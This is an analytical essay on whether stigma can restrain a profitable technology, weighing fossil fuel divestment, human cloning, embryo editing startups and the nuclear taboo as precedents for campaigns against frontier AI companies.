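Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, modeled a polluter that can win back green investors by cleaning up. When those investors refuse its shares, the remaining investors each bear more of the company's risk, so they pay less for the shares. The polluter cleans up once the drop in its share price outweighs the cost of cleaning up. With realistic figures, green investors had to control more than 20% of funds before any polluter would clean up, and at the time they controlled at most 10%.

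Berk and van Binsbergen asked instead how much divestment raises the cost of capital, and found that a short formula gives a close approximation:

*Rise in cost of capital ≈ P × D × s/(1 − s) × (1 − ρ²)*

- **P** is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors want for owning shares in general instead of something safe.
- **D** is the fraction of the stock market, by value, that the campaign targets.
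- **s** is the fraction of investors' money whose owners refuse to hold the targeted shares. The remaining investors have to take on those shares, so the burden on each of them grows with s/(1 − s).
- **ρ** is the correlation between the targeted shares and the rest of the market, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together.

The last term matters most now. If oil shares and other shares move almost in step, an investor can hold more oil shares and fewer others without taking much extra risk, and will ask for very little extra return. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton that some investors will take more of the "dirty" stocks "for almost no inducement".

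Berk and van Binsbergen's calculation for the United States assumes that the risk premium is 6%, the targeted companies make up 27% of the market, 2% of the money refuses to hold them, and the correlation is 0.93. Multiplying 0.06 by 0.27, 0.0204 and 0.135 gives about 0.000045, or 0.45 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point); they report 0.44. For the share in the example above, investors would want 8.0045% instead of 8%, and the price would fall by 7 cents.

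The table applies the same formula to larger boycotts.

| Money that refuses the shares | Rise in cost of capital (percentage points) | Price of the $125 share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0045 | $124.93 |
| 33% | 0.11 | $123.34 |
| 50% | 0.22 | $121.67 |
| 80% | 0.88 | $112.67 |

The 33% in the second row, which comes from the industry's own trade groups, is about the highest estimate anyone has offered of socially conscious investing. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that over 80% of the market would have to abstain before companies changed their plans much. Their threshold is far above the older model's 20% partly because the older model concerns whether polluters clean up, while theirs concerns whether companies shrink. A small penalty may be enough to make a polluter clean up if it can do so cheaply, but it takes a large one to make a profitable business shrink. An oil company cannot cheaply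 stop producing oil, and a frontier AI company cannot cheaply stop training frontier models, so the higher threshold is more relevant to both.

Berk and van Binsbergen also checked their result against share prices. The world's largest social index fund buys the shares in FTSE4Good, an index of American companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. If ethical investors moved prices, a company's shares should jump when it joins the index. The average rise was 0.24%, too small to distinguish from chance.

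The formula leaves out the indirect effect. It assumes that the remaining investors expect the same profits as before and want compensation only for holding a less balanced set of shares. In the earlier example, a one-in-ten chance of a carbon tax lowered the company's value by 5%, which is more than the formula gives for a boycott by half of all investors.

### The South African precedent

The fossil fuel campaigners were inspired by the boycott of apartheid South Africa. Ansar and colleagues report that churches pledged in 1980 to withdraw $250 million from banks with ties to the country. In 1986 and 1987, Harvard and Columbia sold shares in companies that operated there, and Congress imposed sanctions in the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986.

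Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, examined share prices around announcements of new sanctions, shareholder pressure and companies' decisions to leave South Africa. They found little discernible effect on the companies and banks involved, or on South Africa's own markets. The companies did so little business in South Africa that leaving could hardly have changed their value.

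For the same reason, the study cannot show whether the boycott helped to end apartheid. Campaigners wanted to isolate a government, and they could have done so without moving the share price of an American manufacturer. Congress acted at the height of the university campaign, which is consistent with the theory that stigma works by prompting legislation, but it was also responding to years of unrest inside South Africa.

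### Evidence of a larger effect

Oil and gas companies raise most of their money from lenders. Between 2000 and 2015, about 64% came from bank loans, 26% from bonds and only 10% from new shares. These figures come from Cojoianu and colleagues, who collected 19,057 loans, bond issues and share issues by oil and gas companies in 33 countries. They tested whether the companies raised less where more institutions had pledged to divest.

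A 1% increase in the assets covered by divestment pledges in a country was associated with a 0.11% decrease in the money its oil and gas companies raised the next year. At that rate, doubling the pledged assets would be associated with a decrease of about 7%. The estimate controls for the industry's revenue and output, the country's wealth and environmental policies, and lasting differences between countries.

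Cojoianu and colleagues calculate that in the United Kingdom in 2015, an extra $1 billion in the assets of institutions that had pledged to divest was associated with about $350 million less in oil and gas fundraising. Withdrawn money cannot explain a decrease this large, because British endowments had about 5% of their assets in fossil fuel shares, so an institution with $1 billion had perhaps $50 million to sell. The link came from pledges by charities, churches, governments and other organizations outside finance. Pledges by banks, insurers, pension funds and other financial organizations, which have the most money, showed no significant link to fundraising.

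We would expect this pattern if pledges spread disapproval and banks responded to it. But we would also expect it if growing hostility to oil in a country led to both the pledges and the lenders' caution, in which case the pledges themselves might have had no effect. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, lenders appear to have pulled back where the industry was unpopular, which is more than the share models would predict.

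*Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?* (Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues, 2020) found that banks in countries with many divestment pledges and strict environmental policies provided more finance to oil and gas companies abroad. The 2019 draft had found no such shift, so the result may depend on the method of analysis. The worldwide trend is clearer. Francisco Ascui, one of the researchers, said in University of Edinburgh Business School's *Research Shows Fossil Fuel Divestment Works* (2021) that oil and gas finance had grown by over 8% a year since the movement began. Opponents of stigmatizing AI companies expect AI development to move abroad, as some oil and gas finance did in the 2020 findings.

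Publicity also seems to matter. Gas Outlook's *Viral divestment pledges tank gas, oil major shares* describes research in which divestment pledges that went viral on social media lowered the share prices of oil and gas companies. Such a fall raises the cost of capital only if it lasts. Shell warned shareholders in its annual report that the divestment campaign could have a "material adverse effect" on its share price and access to capital markets, according to S&P Global. But companies list many risks in annual reports to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that the campaign had cost Shell anything.

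### When dearer capital makes a company dirtier

Divestment campaigns try to raise companies' cost of capital, but *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2024) found that high-emitting companies tend to pollute more for each dollar of sales when that cost rises.

One example is Martin Marietta, which supplies heavy building materials. It spent money on cleaner production and cut its carbon emissions from 0.84 tons per ton of cement in 2016 to 0.77 in 2019. If it went back to its 2016 methods, it would emit about a million tons more a year, 30 times the total emissions of the insurance company Travelers. Ethical investors prefer Travelers, but an insurer has almost no emissions to cut, whatever its cost of capital.

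The reason is that cleaner production costs money now and pays it back slowly. At a cost of capital of 8%, $100 due in ten years is worth $46 today, while at 10% it is worth only $39. The same increase barely changes the value of money due next year. A company under financial pressure therefore prefers to keep its old plant running and to skimp on pollution control.

Hartzmark and Shue tested how companies' emissions respond to many kinds of financial shock, such as an industry-wide slump. Swedroe reports that for high-emitting companies, a rise of one percentage point in the cost of capital was associated with 6.2 more metric tons of emissions per million dollars of sales. Low-emitting companies showed no significant response.

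None of these shocks came from divestment, and the researchers take no position on whether ethical investors have changed any company's cost of capital. They also measured emissions relative to sales. A company that pollutes more per dollar but sells much less can still do less total damage, which would satisfy a campaigner who wants the industry to shrink. Miller and Elmore want frontier AI companies to shrink or stop, so for them the finding is a warning about the period before that happens. A company short of money might cut long-term safety research, which brings in no revenue soon, before it cuts spending on its next model. Nobody has tested whether AI companies behave this way.

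### Whether the campaign changed the debate

Radicals can help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole cause look extreme. Sociologists call both "radical flank effects". *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (Schifeling and Hoffman, 2019) looked for these effects by using software to map which people and ideas appeared together in about 42,000 news articles on climate change between 2011 and 2015.

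Divestment itself gained limited ground in the coverage. But as McKibben and 350.org entered the debate, a carbon tax and other older proposals that American politicians had treated as marginal received more attention and gained legitimacy. A tax looked moderate compared with a demand to shut down the oil industry.

Supporters of the campaign also say that divestment brought the terms "stranded assets" and "carbon budget" into public use, according to a University of Cambridge report on both sides' arguments. Stranded assets are investments that lose their value early, such as oil reserves that nobody will be allowed to burn. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit without passing a given temperature. Opponents, speaking to the university, called divestment a hollow gesture that took the place of more useful action.

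Between 2011 and 2015, the Obama administration also limited emissions from power plants, and governments negotiated the Paris climate agreement. Either could have brought a carbon tax into the news without McKibben's help. The United States still has no federal carbon tax. But if the effect is real, it gives campaigners against AI companies a reason to make demands that they don't expect to win. A call to ostracize AI researchers could make a licensing law seem mild, though it could also persuade legislators that everyone who worries about AI is a fanatic.

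### Petroleum engineering students

Ansar and colleagues list potential employees among the people a bad image scares away, and oil companies have complained of trouble attracting young people. Enrollment in petroleum engineering departments offers a way to check this, because the degree leads to few jobs outside oil and gas. Lloyd Heinze of Texas Tech University, who has long collected the departments' figures, found that US undergraduate enrollment in the subject fell by about three-quarters between 2014 and the early 2020s. The divestment campaign grew fastest in the same period.

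The oil price also collapsed in this period, from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, and companies laid off many thousands of workers. Enrollment had collapsed once before, from about 11,000 students in 1983 to fewer than 2,000 by the early 1990s. That followed the price crash of the 1980s, when nobody was campaigning against oil shares over the climate. Enrollment then rose with the oil price until 2014, although climate change was already a prominent political issue by then.

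The oil price explains petroleum engineering enrollment less well after 2020. Oil passed $100 again in 2022, and petroleum engineers' starting salaries were among the highest for any bachelor's degree, yet enrollment stayed far below its former level. Some students may have stayed away because they thought the work was wrong. Others had seen two rounds of mass layoffs in six years, or expected the world to need less oil by the middle of their careers. Students who stayed away out of that kind of prudence would come back if the prospects improved.

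American crude output set records in 2023 and again in 2024, even though far fewer petroleum engineers were in training. Companies can hire mechanical and chemical engineers instead, and wells now yield more than they used to.

### Retreat and reversal

Opponents of divestment responded with financial pressure of their own. In 2021 Texas restricted state investment in financial firms that boycott energy companies, and other Republican-led states passed similar laws. Banks that had worried about criticism from climate campaigners now also risked losing business from state treasurers. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had pledged to align their lending with climate targets. The alliance shut down in October 2025.

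Harvard's president announced in 2021 that the university would let its remaining fossil fuel investments expire, and several large institutions followed. In *Harvard Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment. Has It Kept Its Promise?*, Hernandez, Mancini and Santelli (2026), three students who lead the campus group that campaigned for the promise, accuse Harvard of breaking it. They write that Harvard's investment managers published no climate report in 2025, and that an abridged report in October 2026 left out how much of the $68 billion endowment remained tied to fossil fuels.

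The students also point to a fund, mostly owned by Harvard, that indirectly holds shares in Sable Offshore, a company that has resumed pumping oil off California. A second account, worth $225.4 million, appears to be managed by a firm that invests in oil and gas as well as other energy, but no public record lists its holdings. The students concede that none of this technically breaks the 2021 promise. They suspect that Harvard may be yielding to pressure from budget cuts and a hostile federal government. If they are right, the promise lost much of its force within five years even though Harvard never withdrew it. Campaigners had spent nine years winning it.

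## Human cloning: a ban that scientists supported

Human cloning, one of Miller's precedents, was condemned before anyone could do it, and much of the condemnation came from biologists. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has produced verified evidence of a cloned human baby. Tobacco and oil companies, by contrast, had made large profits for decades before campaigners targeted them.

In July 1996, researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland produced a lamb named Dolly from a cell of an adult ewe. They moved the cell's nucleus, which holds almost all its DNA, into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, and a surrogate mother carried the embryo. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. The team announced the result in *Nature* in February 1997. In principle, the same method could copy a person.

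President Clinton called human cloning "morally unacceptable", as *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* recounts. In March 1997 he barred federal money for it and asked privately funded researchers to refrain. Britain's fertility regulator announced that the cloning method required a license and that it would issue none for treating patients. That September the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, which represented tens of thousands of scientists, endorsed a voluntary five-year moratorium on cloning people. Ian Wilmut, who had led the Dolly team, also opposed it. In 2001 he and the biologist Rudolf Jaenisch warned in a *Science* article titled "Don't Clone Humans!" that most cloned animals die before birth or soon after.

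Leading scientists favored a legal ban over a voluntary moratorium. In 2002 a panel of the US National Academies recommended a ban with substantial penalties, partly because private fertility clinics could ignore a promise made by university researchers.

### Which came first, the stigma or the law

People were arguing about the morality of cloning long before Dolly the sheep. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg defended cloning in 1966 as a way to improve the human race, and the Protestant theologians Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher then took opposite sides, according to *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*. By 2001, 88% of Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong.

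Some legislatures also acted before Dolly. Pattinson and Caulfield (2004), in *Variations and voids*, surveyed the rules in 30 countries. Spain had outlawed human cloning in 1988 and Germany in 1990, and laws in Austria, Iceland and Sweden covered it explicitly or implicitly. Mexico and Peru followed within five months of the Dolly announcement. By 2004, 23 of the 30 countries had national legislation, and none had adopted a law or guideline that allowed cloning a baby.

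Miller claims that stigma has to precede effective regulation, and this history fits that claim better than tobacco's does. Widespread disapproval also let governments act fast. In November 2001 an English court agreed with the Pro-Life Alliance, an anti-abortion group, that embryos made by the Dolly method fell outside Britain's 1990 embryo law. Within three weeks Parliament made it a crime to place such an embryo in a woman.

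The United States never passed a federal ban. The House of Representatives voted for one in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate could not agree on whether to ban research on cloned embryos too. Some states have their own bans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims authority over any attempt. Still, stigma had led most American biologists to renounce cloning people before any law made it punishable. The laws mattered more for people who didn't care what biologists thought.

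International agreements added less. A Council of Europe protocol of January 1998 prohibits creating a person genetically identical to another, living or dead, but only 23 of the council's 47 members had ratified it by 2017 (Langlois, 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*). France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty in 2001. Some governments refused to ban only the cloning of babies, because they thought that would endorse cloning embryos for research. Others wanted to do that research and refused a wider ban. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration, adopted by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, discussed a convention from 2008 to 2011, then dropped the idea.

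Almost every government disapproved of cloned babies, but a side dispute still prevented a treaty. Governments that all feared superintelligence could likewise fail to agree on which AI models to restrict.

### What biologists gave up

Most biologists gave up very little by condemning the cloning of babies. They could still grow a cloned embryo in a dish for a few days and take stem cells from it, which they hoped would lead to new treatments. In the late 1990s people began to call this "therapeutic" cloning, as opposed to "reproductive" cloning. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which opposes both, calls the distinction spurious.

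There was less agreement about cloning for research. In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, the President's Council on Bioethics (2002) unanimously opposed cloning to produce children, but split ten to seven over whether to halt research cloning for four years. Pattinson and Caulfield found that 17 of the 30 countries they studied did not permit research cloning and up to 13 might permit it. Britain and Belgium had passed laws to allow it, and China allowed it by regulation. In 2013 a team at Oregon Health & Science University obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. Meanwhile, companies began selling clones of cattle, horses and pets.

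The rule against reproductive cloning is also easy to apply, because a scientist breaks it only by placing a cloned embryo in a womb. AI has no equally clear line between acceptable systems and the kind critics fear. A frontier AI company would also have to give up much more than cloning researchers did, since the powerful general models that worry critics are the products it sells.

### The people who tried anyway

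In December 2002 a company called Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. Clonaid belonged to the Raelians, a religious movement that teaches that extraterrestrials created humanity. The company promised DNA tests but never allowed any, and nobody has confirmed that the child exists.

Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist, planned to clone infertile people for $50,000 or more, according to *Do you have more information on human cloning*, a page on Probe Ministries' Christian advocacy site. He later claimed to have placed cloned embryos in several women, but no verified birth followed.

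Public condemnation did not stop either project. If stigma kept human cloning from succeeding, it did so by keeping away the scientists best at cloning animals. Stigma would work less well in AI if even a few highly skilled teams were willing to put up with it.

### He Jiankui

In 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke a closely related norm. That November he announced that he had altered the DNA of human embryos and that twin girls had resulted. He had used Crispr, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to make the girls immune to HIV. Changes to an embryo can pass to all its descendants, unlike edits to a patient's blood or liver cells.

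Other scientists immediately condemned the experiment. They said that the technology was too new for human reproduction and that the change amounted to enhancement (Mullin, 2025, *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*). More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement against it, and the university fired He Jiankui in January 2019. That December, a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, an existing offense of the kind Miller would use against AGI researchers. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

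The norm led to He Jiankui's punishment but did not stop him. Miller expected colleagues to report violations, but none of the several American scientists who had heard about the plan beforehand went public, though some objected privately. The experiment also passed an ethics review, with documents that Chinese investigators said were forged. Still, no other team has since announced the birth of a gene-edited baby.

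### Other reasons for the restraint

Stigma may deserve only part of the credit, because human cloning was also dangerous and unprofitable. The New Atlantis explains that a nucleus from an adult cell, such as a skin cell, may keep acting as it did there instead of directing the growth of an embryo. Defects in the placenta cause many of the miscarriages in cloning. Langlois notes that supporters and opponents of human cloning mostly agreed it would be unethical to attempt it while it was so unsafe.

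Cloning primates has become possible since then. In 2018 a Chinese team reported two healthy cloned macaques after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Those clones came from fetal cells, while two others made from adult cells died soon after birth. *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry* cites a 2020 study that also produced healthy macaques. Nobody has rushed to repeat this in humans, but a doctor who tried and got similar results would put many women through failed pregnancies for each healthy child.

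Companies clone cattle and pets despite low success rates, because they can discard failed attempts and few customers object. With humans, the same failures would mean miscarriages and dead or disabled children, which most people find intolerable. So the technical difficulty held back human cloning largely because of people's moral views, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Human cloning also offered little profit. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and at Zavos's price of $50,000, a clinic with 1,000 clients a year would take in only $50 million. It would need 200,000 clients to match the $10 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2023.

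Few scientists could do the work needed to clone a human, though fertility clinics around the world already had microscopes and staff trained to handle human eggs. More importantly, most biologists depended on public funders, universities and ethics boards, which could end the career of anyone who cloned a human. An engineer at a frontier AI company depends on none of these, and the employer may welcome work that outsiders condemn.

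### Whether the precedent carries over to AI

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could have profited from a technology but held back out of concern for others. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, omits human cloning and includes genetic engineering of humans only as a plausible case that the group has not investigated.

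The group has studied three cases in detail, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares:

- **Geoengineering.** Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for perhaps a thousandth of that cost. Climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Public opposition led to bans in some countries and costly safety rules in others. American rules raised construction costs about tenfold.
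- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards stood in the way, and no company infected volunteers in defiance of them.

AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back a very valuable technology, especially when they support rules that someone can enforce. It also finds that scientists have the most influence while a field is young and small. After one prominent scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

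In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, replied to people who thought it hopeless to resist a profitable technology. She pointed out that countries with different cultures had barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement. She thought broad condemnation of AI could similarly affect people's choice of jobs, companies' policies and national laws, and she listed "stigmatization of risky actions" among the ways to bring it about.

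Grace probably overstates both how tempting cloning was and how little governments coordinated. She writes that human cloning and genetic modification would make a country more competitive, but a clone takes about twenty years to grow up, so a government would have little reason to hurry. European countries also coordinated through the 1998 protocol. But her main point stands, since many countries adopted similar limits without a binding worldwide treaty.

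Grace also used simple games to ask when a developer should build a dangerous AI. In one of them, building costs 1 unit. If either of two developers builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each of them 10 units. If there is no disaster, a developer who built alone takes 10 units from the other. These are the first developer's average results:

| | The other builds | The other holds back |
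|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

If the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%, each side does best by copying the other. Below 45%, building is the better choice whatever the other side does, and above 90% it never is.

Stigma can be added to the game as a penalty for building. If the penalty is 5 units, the two thresholds fall to 20% and 40%. A developer who puts the risk at 30% would have built whatever the other did, but will now hold back if the other does. If the prize and the losses from disaster are ten times larger, though, the same penalty only lowers the first threshold from 49.5% to 47%. Grace made up her numbers to illustrate the reasoning, but they show why large rewards weaken the comparison with cloning.

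AI Impacts admits that its cases may not show much resistance to temptation, because the benefits of geoengineering or faster vaccines go mostly to the public. It expects companies to keep more of the value that AI creates. Many people have also already built careers in AI, so scientists have probably lost the chance to stop it early. A single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, whereas the cloning norm could survive an occasional violation.

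### Startups that want to edit embryos

Private investors have recently funded startups that challenge the norm against edited babies. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics, and promised to work "in the light, with transparency". NPR (2025) described it as the first company to publicly announce plans to create edited babies. The company broke up after a dispute between its founders and returned its investors' money. Another startup, Bootstrap Bio, closed in late 2025 because it could not raise more money.

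Others have found funding. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised nearly $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, his husband, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Nucleus Genomics, backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, sells embryo screening for $9,999 and pays for research on heritable gene editing at Columbia University. It hopes to eventually offer editing to customers. These details come from a *Financial Times* report summarized in 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026). Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Tie has since founded Origin Genomics, which is testing its methods on cells in New York.

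Stigma seems to put off some investors. Will Harborne of LongGame Ventures told the *Financial Times* that ethical concerns made the firm unwilling to invest in embryo editing for now, but Bootstrap Bio's founder blamed his company's trouble on how few investors understand the technology. Still, a startup needs only a few willing backers. Billionaires who invest their own money answer to fewer people than the pension funds and universities that avoid tobacco shares.

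The companies mostly say they want to prevent serious disease, which the public finds easier to accept. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2020 Pew survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious condition. But majorities in 16 of those countries called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Very few families need editing to avoid disease, because most can screen embryos and choose a healthy one. Researchers estimated in 2019 that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents who would pass a disorder to every embryo. A large market would therefore probably depend on enhancing traits such as height or intelligence, which is more controversial.

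Some of the interest in embryo editing comes from people who also worry about AI. In June 2025 about 100 people discussed embryo editing and related technologies at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that is a base for the LessWrong community. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the organizers, told Undark that AI would probably destroy the world and that a more intelligent generation might have a better chance of preventing it.

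The companies still face legal barriers. For about ten years, Congress has added a clause to its spending bills that stops the FDA from considering trials of edited embryos, which in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. The Broad Institute, which licenses several of the main editing tools, also bars licensees from using them for heritable changes. In 2025, three gene and cell therapy organizations proposed a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

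None of the startups has announced a pregnancy. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Undark cites. The biologist Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, told the Lighthaven audience that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos in another country within 12 to 24 months. The three gene and cell therapy organizations estimate that it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks.

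## Nuclear weapons: a taboo on use while production went on

Unlike human cloning, nuclear weapons acquired their stigma only after the United States dropped them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No country has used one in war since, but nine countries now own about 12,000. Stigma may have stopped leaders from firing the weapons, but thousands of scientists and engineers still built them.

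### Why nobody has used them since 1945

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that deterrence, the fear of a nuclear attack in return, can't fully explain why countries hold back from using nuclear weapons. It is the usual explanation, but nuclear powers also held back against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. The United States did not use the weapons in the ten or so years after 1945, when it had first a monopoly and then an overwhelming lead, or later when it fought North Vietnam and Iraq. The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Nuclear weapons also failed to deter weaker opponents. Argentina attacked Britain in the Falklands in 1982, perhaps because its leaders were confident that Britain would not respond with a nuclear strike.

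Tannenwald argues that countries have refrained from using nuclear weapons partly because people in many countries came to believe that using them first is wrong. She thinks that without this belief, some country would probably have used the weapons during the Cold War. She accepts that luck also played a part, and she does not say that the belief accounts for most of the restraint.

In the 1950s, many American officials expected small nuclear weapons to become ordinary military equipment. Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's top military officer, predicted in 1956 that their use "would become accepted throughout the world". Instead, it became taboo. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), Tannenwald credits this largely to a worldwide antinuclear movement, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons. They built the taboo over the objections of the US government, which wanted to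 keep the option of using nuclear weapons. This is encouraging for critics of AI companies, because they too are much weaker than the organizations they oppose.

### Vietnam

Tannenwald tested her argument on four wars, and Vietnam best shows how the taboo worked. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that nuclear attacks were far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese offensive. McNamara opposed using nuclear weapons, as did Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who objected to the fallout, the political damage and the killing of civilians. Another official, George Ball, warned President Johnson that critics would accuse the United States of using nuclear weapons only against nonwhite people.

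In 1965, Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, described to State Department planners several imaginary weapons in which a nuclear explosion would only propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives at the enemy. The planners opposed all of them, even one in which the nuclear explosion would occur inside the United States. Cohen concluded that officials objected to setting off a nuclear explosive in war, whatever it did to the target.

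In early 1968, while North Vietnamese troops besieged a US Marine base at Khe Sanh, the American commander set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington shut the group down because they feared a leak, but rumors got out and caused a public outcry.

President Nixon had no such scruples, according to Tannenwald. In 1969 his staff planned Operation Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon canceled it after huge antiwar protests that October. Tannenwald sees little reason to doubt that he would have used small nuclear weapons if he could have kept it secret.

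The taboo restrained McNamara because he believed in it, and Nixon because other people did. Restraint like Nixon's works only if other people would find out about a violation. They would find out about a nuclear strike, but an AI company can train a dangerous model without telling anyone outside the company.

Officials also had practical reasons to hold back in Vietnam. They feared a wider war with China or the Soviet Union, and in 1967 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would achieve little against small units scattered in the jungle. Tannenwald replies that officials disagreed about the risk of a wider war, which left more room for moral and political concerns. Some of her evidence comes from memoirs and later interviews, in which officials had reason to make themselves look principled. An internal memo from September 1967 is harder to dismiss. It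 listed seven ways to speed up the war and called the last, using nuclear weapons to turn part of North Vietnam into a wasteland, "virtually unthinkable".

### What Americans tell pollsters

If nuclear use were fully taboo, most people would refuse even to consider it. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this by asking Americans about a hypothetical terrorist laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. The president could attack it with conventional or nuclear missiles. About 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90% chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance.

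Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and cares mainly about whether they would work. Most people who opposed using them seemed to fear setting a precedent that other countries would follow against the United States or its allies.

Their scenario involved a remote target and fairly few deaths. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino used a much harsher one, modeled on President Truman's choice in 1945. In it, Iran has attacked American forces, and the United States has invaded but faces about 20,000 more military deaths if it fights on to Tehran. It could instead drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*, an earlier summary of the research, gave the sample as 620 Americans, whom the polling firm YouGov surveyed in July 2015.

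Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 60% of respondents would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid the 20,000 American deaths. Just under half preferred the strike themselves, so some of those who approved were probably rallying behind a president's decision. Saving soldiers' lives was not the only motive. In another version, the war could end through a deal that left Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as a spiritual figure without political power. According to War on the Rocks, more than 40% still preferred to kill 100,000 civilians.

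In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues varied the numbers in the Iran scenario. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 2,957 American adults, split about equally between Republicans and Democrats. Each respondent read either that the United States would win the ground war but lose 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 more troops, or only that the war was causing political trouble at home. Respondents could instead end the war with a nuclear strike, which killed 100,000 civilians in some versions and 2 million in others.

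People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as the projected American losses rose. The larger strike had significant support even when it would save only 100 soldiers and kill 20,000 Iranians for each soldier saved. Later in the survey, respondents could choose between the ground war and either strike. Some who had been appalled by the smaller strike accepted it as the lesser evil once they saw it next to the larger one. The sample came from a website that pays volunteers to answer surveys, so overall support may differ from the country's, but this matters less for comparisons between the versions.

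The pattern extends beyond the United States. Joshua Schwartz, writing in Lawfare, describes experiments in the United States and India in which 37 to 54% supported nuclear use. Support was no lower when an ally or partner country carried out the attack. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, so the results are weak evidence of how people would feel if they expected retaliation.

These findings are strong evidence against a taboo among the general public but weaker evidence against one among leaders, because someone answering a survey does not have to give the order, face foreign governments or live with the result. Reid Pauly, a political scientist who studied the records of American war games from the Cold War, found that the officials and officers who played were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even in a game. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a more theoretical reply, accepts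 that the experiments have produced "an impressive, if contested, body of evidence", but argues that they rest on a flawed theory and so do little to explain why countries have refrained from using nuclear weapons.

If the taboo survives mainly among the few people who could order a strike, a stigma can work without deep public support. Miller expects AI researchers to give in to public anger, but the nuclear case suggests the opinions of colleagues, allies and senior officials may matter more.

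### Why the taboo did not stop production

The taboo has never covered making or owning the weapons. Under the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, most countries promised never to acquire them, but five could keep theirs for the time being if they promised to pursue disarmament. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, four decades after Hiroshima, and fell steeply as the Cold War ended. It was down to about 12,200 by early 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. China's arsenal had reached at least 600 warheads by then and is growing quickly. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that the United States would spend $946 billion over ten years to run and modernize its nuclear forces.

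The taboo may have encouraged production. A nuclear threat works only if the enemy believes it, and Tannenwald argues that American threats became less believable partly because using the weapons had come to seem so wrong. Planners tried to make up for this with more weapons and more elaborate strategies for using them.

She also found that a stigma on one weapon can make others look acceptable. In the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders hardly considered using nuclear weapons. But the coalition bombed Iraq's power and water systems, which indirectly killed many civilians, and used fuel-air explosives that military officials compared to a small nuclear blast. AI companies could benefit similarly if the public condemned "superintelligence" but saw every other powerful model as ordinary software.

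The taboo may have kept some countries from building weapons at all. Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed they would acquire them, and all three gave up the idea. Treaties, expense and American pressure also discouraged countries from trying, so it is hard to say how much stigma contributed.

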